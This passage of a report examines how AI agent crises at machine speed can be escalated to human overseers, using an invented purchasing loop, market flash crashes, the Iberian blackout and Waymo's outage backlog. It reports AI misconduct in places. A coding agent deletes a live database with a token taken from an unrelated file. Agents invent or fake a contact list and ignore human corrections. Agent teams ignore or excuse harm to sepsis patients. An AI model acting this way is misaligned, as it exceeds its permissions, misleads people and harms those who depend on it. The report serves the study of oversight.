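# Escalating Machine-Speed Agent Interactions to Human Overseers

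## What does it mean to escalate an AI agent crisis to a person?

Escalation means that an automated system passes a decision or a warning to a person with the authority to act on it. Pilots, control-room operators and traders have worked this way for decades, with automation handling routine work and alerting them when something goes wrong. Companies now apply the same arrangement to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as what separates an agent from a fixed workflow or a single prompt. Agents can interact with one another at machine speed, a pace at which many consequential actions happen before a person could read about the first. Whether escalation still protects anyone at that pace depends largely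 on whether the person has time to act.

### The motor order

A small invented example illustrates the difficulty. A firm makes industrial fans and buys the electric motors for them from a supplier. The supplier buys cooling fans from the firm for one in ten of its motors. Each company is therefore the other's customer, and each has an AI agent do its purchasing.

On a Friday at 18:00, the firm's agent raises its order from 400 motors to 500 by sending the new total, 500. The supplier's agent reads this as 500 more, so it books 900, buys copper wire for them from a merchant and orders 50 extra fans from the firm. The firm needs 50 more motors for those fans, so at 18:02 its agent sends a new total of 550. The supplier's agent adds 550 to its books and orders another 55 fans. The firm's total keeps growing by a tenth every two minutes. By 18:20 it is about 1,300 motors, while the supplier's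 books show about 9,700. If both agents had read the number the same way, the order would have settled at 511 within minutes.

Each message in the exchange is a reasonable reply to the one before, but the exchange itself causes harm. This is an interaction crisis, meaning harm that arises from what several agents do to one another and keeps growing until something stops it.

Purchasing with agents on both sides is still rare. Reid and colleagues describe agents from the company Pactum that negotiate for Walmart with people on the supplier's side, and they call the two-sided version a near-term extension. The elements of the motor order are realistic, though. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two companies even when both use the same message format.

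Simulations have shown similar growth. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents played the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next. The agents' best setup cut average costs by up to 80% compared with student teams. But the agents' decisions varied from run to run, and this variation grew further up the chain and over time, so some runs ended in very high costs. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) points to a mechanism that earlier work found in both people and AI agents, which is that they order again because they do not fully count goods already ordered but not yet received. In a small pilot, *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found that the variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer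 demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the far end of the chain. A textbook ordering rule also amplified demand, and repeating the same game changed some figures up to seventeenfold, so the pilot is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

Unintended loops also occur outside supply chains. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents told to relay each other's messages kept replying for at least nine days before their owner stepped in. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit in 47 projects, under 1% of the total. A scan of each project's own code would not find a loop like the motor order, which exists only between two companies.

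### Approval gates and alerts

The overseer is the person who receives the call and has the authority to stop, change or approve what the agents do. In the motor case, this is the firm's purchasing manager. Authority alone is not enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that to intervene, people must understand the situation well enough to recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

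An overseer in the loop approves each action before it happens, while an overseer on the loop watches and steps in when needed. The difference is a matter of degree. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) summarises human-factors research as a continuum on which a system may suggest an action, act unless a person vetoes it, or act and then inform the person.

Escalation today takes two main forms, which roughly match these two positions. The first is the approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of gate in Amazon's Bedrock Agents: a plain confirmation,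 and a "return of control" in which the person can change the details of an action before it runs. In the same account, Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a reviewer. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* notes that the software around the model enforces some checkpoints, while others rely only on a written instruction for the agent to stop.

The second form is the monitor, which lets the agent run and raises an alert during or after the action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical triggers, including sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence. The triggers it describes also halt the agent until it gets an answer, so they work as gates that apply only when something looks wrong.

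The difference matters for timing because a gate holds an action until a person responds, while an alert lets it proceed. If the firm required approval for any motor order above 1,000, the gate would take effect at 18:16, and the loop would stop growing even if nobody answered. But by then the supplier's books would show about 6,100 motors, with copper on order for them, and the gate would not affect the copper order.

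### How people oversee agents today

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. People were the main users of 92.5% of the systems, so few agents worked mainly for other software. Only 31 respondents described their evaluation methods, and 74% of them relied on people to check outputs. The survey probably over-represents the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

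As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions to watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that experienced users still pay attention but supervise differently. Among actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people were less often involved where the work is hardest to follow. The data cover only one company's customers, close to half of the agent actions were software engineering, and an AI model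 did the classifying.

Controls for stepping in are less consistent than the willingness to use them. Staufer and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 30 leading agent products at the end of 2025. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously documented none. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Some products may have undocumented controls, and these figures don't measure how well the oversight works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on what overseers actually do as only beginning.

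### Seven steps and one test

Seven steps separate the first sign of trouble from the moment a human decision has any effect. Both the case and the minutes in the table are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | In the motor case | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor registers that something is wrong | A periodic check picks up the repeated revisions | 3 |
| Alert | The system sends a warning to the right person | A message goes to the purchasing manager | 1 |
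| Notice | The overseer becomes aware of the warning | The manager, at dinner, looks at the phone | 12 |
| Understand | The overseer works out what is going on | The manager compares orders with the supplier's confirmations | 15 |
| Decide | The overseer chooses a response | Pause the agent and ask the supplier to cancel | 5 |
| Act | The overseer gives the command | The manager logs in, pauses the agent and sends the request | 2 |
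| Take effect | The command reaches the agents and what they have set in motion | The supplier's agent clears its queue and cancels the copper | 4 |

The time needed is the sum of the seven, here 42 minutes. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until harm can no longer be prevented or undone. Escalation can work only if the time needed is less than the time available.

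The harm from a delay depends on how fast the losses grow. In the motor case, the first sign comes at 18:02, when an order that normally changes once a week changes for the second time in two minutes. The copper merchant accepts cancellations for twenty minutes, so the first unwanted copper order becomes final at 18:20, 18 minutes after the first sign. The response takes 42 minutes. When the manager's decision takes effect at 18:44, the firm's total is about 4,100 motors, the supplier's books show about 40,000, and copper for some 12,000 unwanted motors can no longer be cancelled. The newer copper orders still can be.

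Passing the test does not guarantee a good outcome, since a manager can make the wrong decision in time. The steps also don't always happen in order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which uses a shorter sequence of detect, understand, decide and intervene, notes that these activities may overlap and that intervention need not wait for a full explanation. A manager who paused everything before investigating would save the 15 minutes of understanding, but the remaining 27 minutes would still be nine minutes too long.

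Gaube and colleagues also use four stages: monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene. These are enough to describe what an overseer does, but they leave out some of the waiting. In the motor case, sending the alert, noticing it and waiting for the intervention to take effect used up 17 minutes, almost all the time available. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) comes closer to a timed account. It proposes testing a handoff on measures that include the accuracy of the trigger, the time until someone acknowledges it, the time until that person is in competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

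Four well-studied human problems stretch particular steps:

- Alert fatigue, the decline in attention to alerts or approval requests because most of them turn out not to matter, delays noticing.
- The out-of-the-loop problem, poorer performance at takeover by people who have only watched the automation, slows understanding; *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents itself wears down the abilities the job requires.
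- Automation surprise, when automation does something its supervisor did not expect and cannot at once explain, holds up understanding and, with it, the decision.
- Handover time, which runs from a takeover request until the person is in effective control and not just touching the controls, covers the stretch from noticing to acting.

A firm can also give people more time to respond. A circuit breaker, an automatic rule that pauses activity when a measured value crosses a limit, works before anyone understands the problem. It helps most if the pause leaves the system in a safe state, where harm does not grow while a person works out what to do.

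### Why several agents are harder to oversee than one

The manager would need far less than 15 minutes to understand the problem if only a single agent were faulty. The firm's log shows a run of 10% increases, each backed by a genuine fan order. The supplier's log shows a good customer buying more and more. A person can see the error only by comparing the two logs. Reid and colleagues describe this as a general property of such systems, because planning and deliberation are spread across many agents and handoffs, and no single log records the whole chain.

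One real example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, went looking for the list and created an empty file with a fitting name. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The file alone could carry the mistake from one agent to the next, so a monitor that read only their messages could have missed how it spread.

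Agents can fail to act on evidence of an error even when it is in their record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. An overseer who relied on the agents to report problems would often have received no warning.

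Escalation is even more limited when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues note that each company keeps its logs and monitoring to itself, and neither can inspect the other's agent. Neither company can reverse a completed deal alone, so reversal requires cooperation, a contract dispute or the courts, all of which move at human speed. The purchasing manager can pause the firm's agent in seconds, but the copper belongs to the supplier, whose overseer may have received no alert because the supplier's system registered the evening's orders as a record sale.

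## How fast do crises among interacting machines unfold?

The purchasing manager had 18 minutes and needed 42. Real crises among machines have given people from a few hundredths of a second to more than a week. In a crisis that lasts under a second, a person can only deal with the aftermath. In one that lasts seconds to minutes, someone who is already watching may be able to carry out a response prepared in advance, but will rarely have time to investigate. A crisis that lasts hours to days gives people time to find out what is wrong.

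### Under a second

Stock markets provide the best evidence on very fast events because exchanges record the time of every trade. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme movements. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 events, or at least a dozen per trading day across the market. The two they illustrate, one crash and one spike, each lasted 25 milliseconds.

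Research shows that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in trouble. In many activities, a person needs at least about one second to notice a cue and physically respond.

Shorter events were more common, with roughly ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, a regular relationship between the size of a price move and its rarity that also holds over longer periods. The pattern no longer held once the count included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. Johnson and colleagues infer that people lose their influence on prices at around these durations, leaving a market made up only of machines. The match with the grandmaster's reaction time is suggestive, but the price data do not record who was trading, and the researchers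 accept that other explanations may emerge.

The paper's own explanation is crowding. In its model, N traders choose among strategies that respond to the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) different strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they use little history and m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so with 1,000 traders, an average of more than 60 would share each strategy and buy or sell together. When traders outnumber strategies like this, the typical price swing grows in proportion to N, even if no program malfunctions, whereas it grows roughly with the square root of N when strategies outnumber traders. Quadrupling the number of traders would therefore make swings four times as large in the crowded market and about twice as large in the varied one.

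Late information may also set off such events. In *To slow, or not to slow?*, Johnson (2017) examines half a second of trading in one company's shares. Three batches of delayed price reports each arrived a few milliseconds before an abrupt price change. He suggests that programs that received only the slower reports reacted to old trades as if they were a new burst of activity. This is a correlation in a single example, but the supplier's agent in the motor order made a similar error when it treated an updated total as a new order.

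Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two more recent years, and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. They attribute the events mainly to poor liquidity, meaning too few standing orders to absorb a trade without a large change in price. The difference between the best buying and selling prices, which widens when liquidity is low, tended to grow before an event began, and the largest jumps tended to come with small trading volumes. The likely sequence is that traders cancel standing orders, which leaves gaps between the remaining prices, and the next order to buy or sell immediately moves the price across a gap. People, as well as programs, can cancel standing orders and place immediate ones.

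In both studies, extreme price moves happen too quickly for a person to intervene, but the proposed causes differ. Johnson and colleagues attribute these moves to programs that crowd into the same strategy. Henrichs and colleagues think the short, isolated events look more like a brief shortage of orders than a chain of machine reactions, although they do not rule out other mechanisms. If Henrichs and colleagues are right, some of these events barely count as interaction crises, since a single order can cause most of the movement. The cause matters for prevention, though not for an overseer, who would be too late in either case. More varied strategies would reduce crowding but might do little for a market short of orders.

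Prices also do not reliably correct themselves. Henrichs and colleagues found that most prices stayed at their extreme immediately after the event. It became clear within the next 50 to 100 trades whether a stock would recover almost completely or only in part.

### Seconds to minutes

The Flash Crash of May 2010 and the runaway orders of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 both lasted minutes, but there is a better record of what operators were able to do during a power grid failure. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds. The collapse involved generators and their protective equipment, not AI agents, but it still followed the pattern of an interaction crisis because each machine responded to the conditions around it and made them worse for the others.

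The cascade worked through reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Voltage rises when too little equipment absorbs reactive power. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it, but their protective equipment disconnected them when the voltage got too high. Each disconnection left less equipment absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators.

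An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, conducted the official investigation. The times below come from ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Seconds from the start of the rise | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
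| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 77 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
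| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link to France fails and the system collapses |

Earlier that day, between 12:03 and 12:22, power on the grid oscillated twice, and operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Those measures also raised the voltage. Operators could lower it with equipment called shunt reactors, but they had disconnected some of these when the oscillations briefly pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Connecting the rest required manual decisions and switching, and operators did not have time. The panel recommends automating the reactors.

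Automatic defences did not stop the collapse either. Power Magazine reports that these defences, which disconnect customers in an emergency, worked as designed. But they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall, and they could not halt a cascade driven by high voltage. A fast automatic response helps only if its designers anticipated the kind of failure that occurs.

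The time the operators had depends on which event counts as the first detectable sign. They had at most 84 seconds from the general rise in voltage, and only 27 from the Granada disconnection. The oscillations began half an hour before the collapse, and ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, two hours before the collapse. But these early signs did not clearly point to a blackout. By 12:32, the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, within the normal range. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors and describes it as the first of its kind, so the operators had no earlier example to compare it with.

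Spain's voltage was more than 1.1 times its reference value for 16 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), which reprints part of the panel's report. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Investigators use that scale after the event, but an alarm with the same 30-second threshold would have given no warning before the blackout.

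PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, suffered an even faster failure. It involved only one AI agent, so it was not an interaction crisis, but it shows how much the time available depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the failure to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

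Crane, the founder of PocketOS, publicly alerted the chief executive of Railway, the firm hosting the database, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning its customers had no bookings for people arriving to collect cars. On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports Railway's statement that its team restored everything 30 minutes after the chief executive and Crane connected. Crane's earlier post quotes a reply from the chief executive, so the alert seems to have reached him well before the repair began. Most of the delay therefore came from getting someone to act on the alert.

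The data had been recoverable all along. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway kept separate copies off-site, but that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer. He adds that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the programming interface the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. An agent can still order a deletion just as quickly, but an owner who notices within ten minutes now has almost two days to reverse it.

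### Hours to days

Machine speed does not always produce a fast crisis. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents relayed each other's messages for at least nine days, and the AI Village agents searched for a nonexistent contact list for four. Neither problem escalated as the motor order did. When a loop merely repeats, each round uses about the same resources as the last, so an owner who steps in a day late loses about one more day's worth.

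However, having more time did not make the intervention in the AI Village effective. The people who corrected the agents completed all of the seven steps that come before acting, but their action had no effect. Agents can ignore a correction posted in a chat unless something forces them to follow it.

Very fast events can also form part of a slower crisis. Henrichs and colleagues found that extreme price movements came in clusters, so a day with several was often followed by more. The clearest cluster ran from 25 to 28 January 2021, during a short squeeze, in which investors who have bet on falling prices rush to buy shares, pushing prices up. On 28 January alone there were 492 events, a third of the year's total, and 444 of them were in American Airlines shares. Nobody could have interrupted any single movement, but over the four days exchanges and trading firms had time to look at what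 was happening and change the conditions for later ones.

### Growth rate and reversibility

The purchasing agents show why the pace of individual actions is a poor guide to the urgency of a crisis. Suppose their loop has caused a loss of $1,000 when the first sign appears. The table compares two rates at which the loss could grow. In the first, it grows by a tenth every two minutes, as the firm's order did. In the second, it doubles every two minutes, reaching $1,000 × 2^(t/2) after t minutes.

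| Minutes after the first sign | Growing by a tenth every two minutes | Doubling every two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,611 | $32,000 |
| 20 | $2,594 | $1.02 million |
| 42 | $7,400 | $2.1 billion |

The agents exchange messages equally often in both columns, and the manager takes the same 42 minutes to respond. At the slower rate, the delay costs the firm a few thousand dollars. At the faster rate, the loss passes $1 million before the manager works out what is wrong. The $2.1 billion figure is unrealistic because a credit limit or a copper shortage would stop the growth long before then, but a small firm would already be bankrupt when that happened.

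By the same arithmetic, slowing a loss's growth gives the manager more time than catching it earlier or being able to survive a larger one. If the loss doubles every d minutes, it takes d × log₂(limit ÷ starting loss) minutes to reach a given limit. With a two-minute doubling time, a $1,000 loss reaches $1 million in about 20 minutes. Catching it at $500 adds only one doubling, or two minutes, and being able to survive a loss ten times as large adds less than seven minutes. But if the loss doubled every 20 minutes, the manager would have ten times as long, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

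Making actions reversible can give overseers more time to respond, even if a crisis still grows fast. If the copper merchant had accepted cancellations for an hour instead of 20 minutes, every unwanted order could still have been cancelled when the manager's decision took effect. There would have been more orders to cancel, but the buyer would not have had to pay for any unwanted copper.

Undoing damage can also take far longer than causing it. According to Power Magazine, Portugal's grid was not fully restored until 00:22 the next morning and Spain's until about 04:00, after several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish system had failed. Restoring the data at PocketOS did not undo the disruption to rental companies that Saturday. When a single irreversible action does all the harm, slowing the agent down helps only if someone is watching. If the first alert came after such a deletion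 had finished, the owner would be no better off if it had taken an hour instead of nine seconds.

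## Do agents call for help in time, and what if many call at once?

An owner with 48 hours to reverse a deletion can do so only if they know about it. In an interaction crisis, the call to overseers may come late or never, because each agent's own behaviour looks normal. When many agents run into the same problem, their calls may arrive faster than people can answer them.

### Three triggers

A call can start when an agent asks for help, a monitor flags something unusual, or a measured value crosses a fixed threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the first and third by having an agent escalate when the cost exceeds what it may spend on its own. The agent also escalates on the usual triggers of low confidence and irreversible actions.

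In the motor order, the supplier's agent could have followed this rule and still called nobody. It took every message for a genuine sale, so it had no reason to doubt itself. Each copper purchase was reversible when the agent made it, because the merchant still accepted cancellations. If the spending limit applied to each purchase separately, the growing total would never have counted toward that limit.

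A monitor that checks one agent at a time has the same weakness. Agents also rarely report each other. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent at fault or its coordinator flagged a problem in 17, a tool or checking step did so in nine, and another agent did so in only three. In 14 more runs, an agent expressed doubt but nobody acted on it.

The calls may also come late. In the typical run, the error occurred less than a fifth of the way through, and about two-thirds of the run then passed before it became visible. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent checker reading the evidence the agents ignored could have caught 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun the tasks with such a checker.

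A fixed threshold works even if no agent or monitor understands what is wrong, but someone has to choose the right quantity to measure. The limit of 1,000 motors triggers only four minutes before the first unwanted copper order becomes final. A limit of 600 would trigger at 18:04, but it would also produce more calls about ordinary large orders, adding to alert fatigue. A limit on how often an order may change would trigger at 18:02, on the second revision, without restricting order size.

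### How well agents judge when to ask

The best measurements of whether agents ask at the right moments come from benchmarks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory instructions. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but received the missing information only if a question addressed one of the gaps.

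For each kind of task, the table gives the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking and the share of its questions that were relevant.

| Model | Database: gaps resolved | Database: relevant questions | Software: gaps resolved | Software: relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
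| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The best result still left almost 40% of the gaps unresolved, and about half of all questions were irrelevant. With full information, the models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to find out what to ask. On the software tasks, the best model completed only 9%.

Most gaps became apparent only once work was under way, so asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database task when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task.

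Newer models have since replaced all four, and the skill appears trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions that resolved gaps, and it got better at both asking and completing tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. The benchmark's tasks contain far more gaps than ordinary work, so the results are weak evidence of how often deployed agents ask. A single careful agent could find every gap in the benchmark, but in the motor order neither company could find the error from its own records alone, so an interaction crisis is probably a harder case.

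Whether an agent asks for help also depends on how accurate it thinks it is. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the choice as weighing the cost of acting on a wrong decision against the cost of a person's time. If a review costs $5, an error costs $100, and the reviewer decides correctly, asking is cheaper on average whenever the agent's chance of being wrong is above 5%. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time but estimates 2% will not ask, even though it should.

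In tests on decisions such as loan approval, content moderation and demand forecasting, the models misjudged their own accuracy and differed widely in how readily they escalated. A company that switches models could therefore get far more or far fewer calls for help on the same work.

### Why agent teams let problems pass

A team may fail to deal with a problem that one of its members would have handled alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a group does less to prevent harm because someone else could act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also occurs among AI agents. The study compared a single agent with a team of agents running the same model, in which a project manager split the task among eight coders. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another directly.

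One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating enough of the test patients to catch 95% of cases would exceed the budget. The experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

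Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. So a good result for a single agent, or for a team on a different task, is a poor guide to how a team will behave.

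To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents, and agents in teams that did notice harm were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. Across the five models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. After the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fits less well in the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

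Several obvious remedies failed or helped only partly. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat partly improved results on the sepsis task with two models. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report any safety concern to the project manager, a rule much like those companies write for agents reporting to people. The reporting rule probably failed because it takes effect only after someone notices a problem, and the teams did too little testing to find one.

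Appointing a safety lead worked better. The project manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed that coder to change any file. This closed the sepsis gap for three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a written safety specification, which the project manager shared with every coder before work began. On the sepsis task, the combination brought teams back to the single agent's level with all five models. On the news task, it fell clearly short only with Opus 4.6, where an eight-point gap remained.

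All five models belong to Anthropic's Claude family. The agents had no person to call, so the study measured whether they fixed problems themselves. Its main remedy, which also applies to escalation, is to give one agent the job of checking the combined result and the authority to act on what it finds. The motor order had no such agent, and neither company could have appointed one with authority over the other's purchases.

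### The San Francisco blackout

The opposite failure occurred on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it can proceed, and waits until someone answers. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00.

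The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. The times below come from Waymo's filing and from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's emergency services.

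| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then blocks |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline to have the car moved |
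| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a fire crew |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the second car |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A city bus or tram waited 41 minutes behind a stalled car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road.

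Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. The total overstates the effect of the traffic signals being out, because it includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. The city's count of 42 reported incidents probably understates the disruption, because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

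Waymo and the city also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. But firefighters who reached the substation at 14:20 had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, and the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March that problems started almost immediately. By either account, Waymo had useful warning, since the first signals failed almost six hours before it suspended service and the surge in requests began nearly an hour before.

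According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said at the hearing that the delay happened because the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic, and because Waymo's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips.

Experts initially told Axios that they suspected a loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from remote staff. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the later evidence better, since most of the cars eventually moved on without anyone retrieving them. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that poor sorting and assignment of requests can lengthen delays beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He also noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others. In such a jam, staff who answer requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until another one does. In Fortune (2025), the vehicle-safety expert Philip Koopman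 called the episode an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not seem to be at fault.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers on the emergency hotline. Dispatchers were on hold, though theirs were probably the most important calls of the evening because they knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire crew.

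Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. No single car could have raised this alarm, because each request was routine and only the number of requests was unusual. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there no longer need to ask remote staff about dark signals, according to a Waymo director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

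This fix removes the human check that caused the backlog. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do without it, because Waymo has not said how many of those crossings followed a confirmation. The fix also addresses only one kind of problem. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

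### Why the queue outlasts the surge

A brief surge in requests can cause long delays. In an invented example, 30 overseers each need one minute per request, so together they can clear 30 a minute. Normally, 20 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. Then a shared problem raises arrivals to 60 a minute for 20 minutes.

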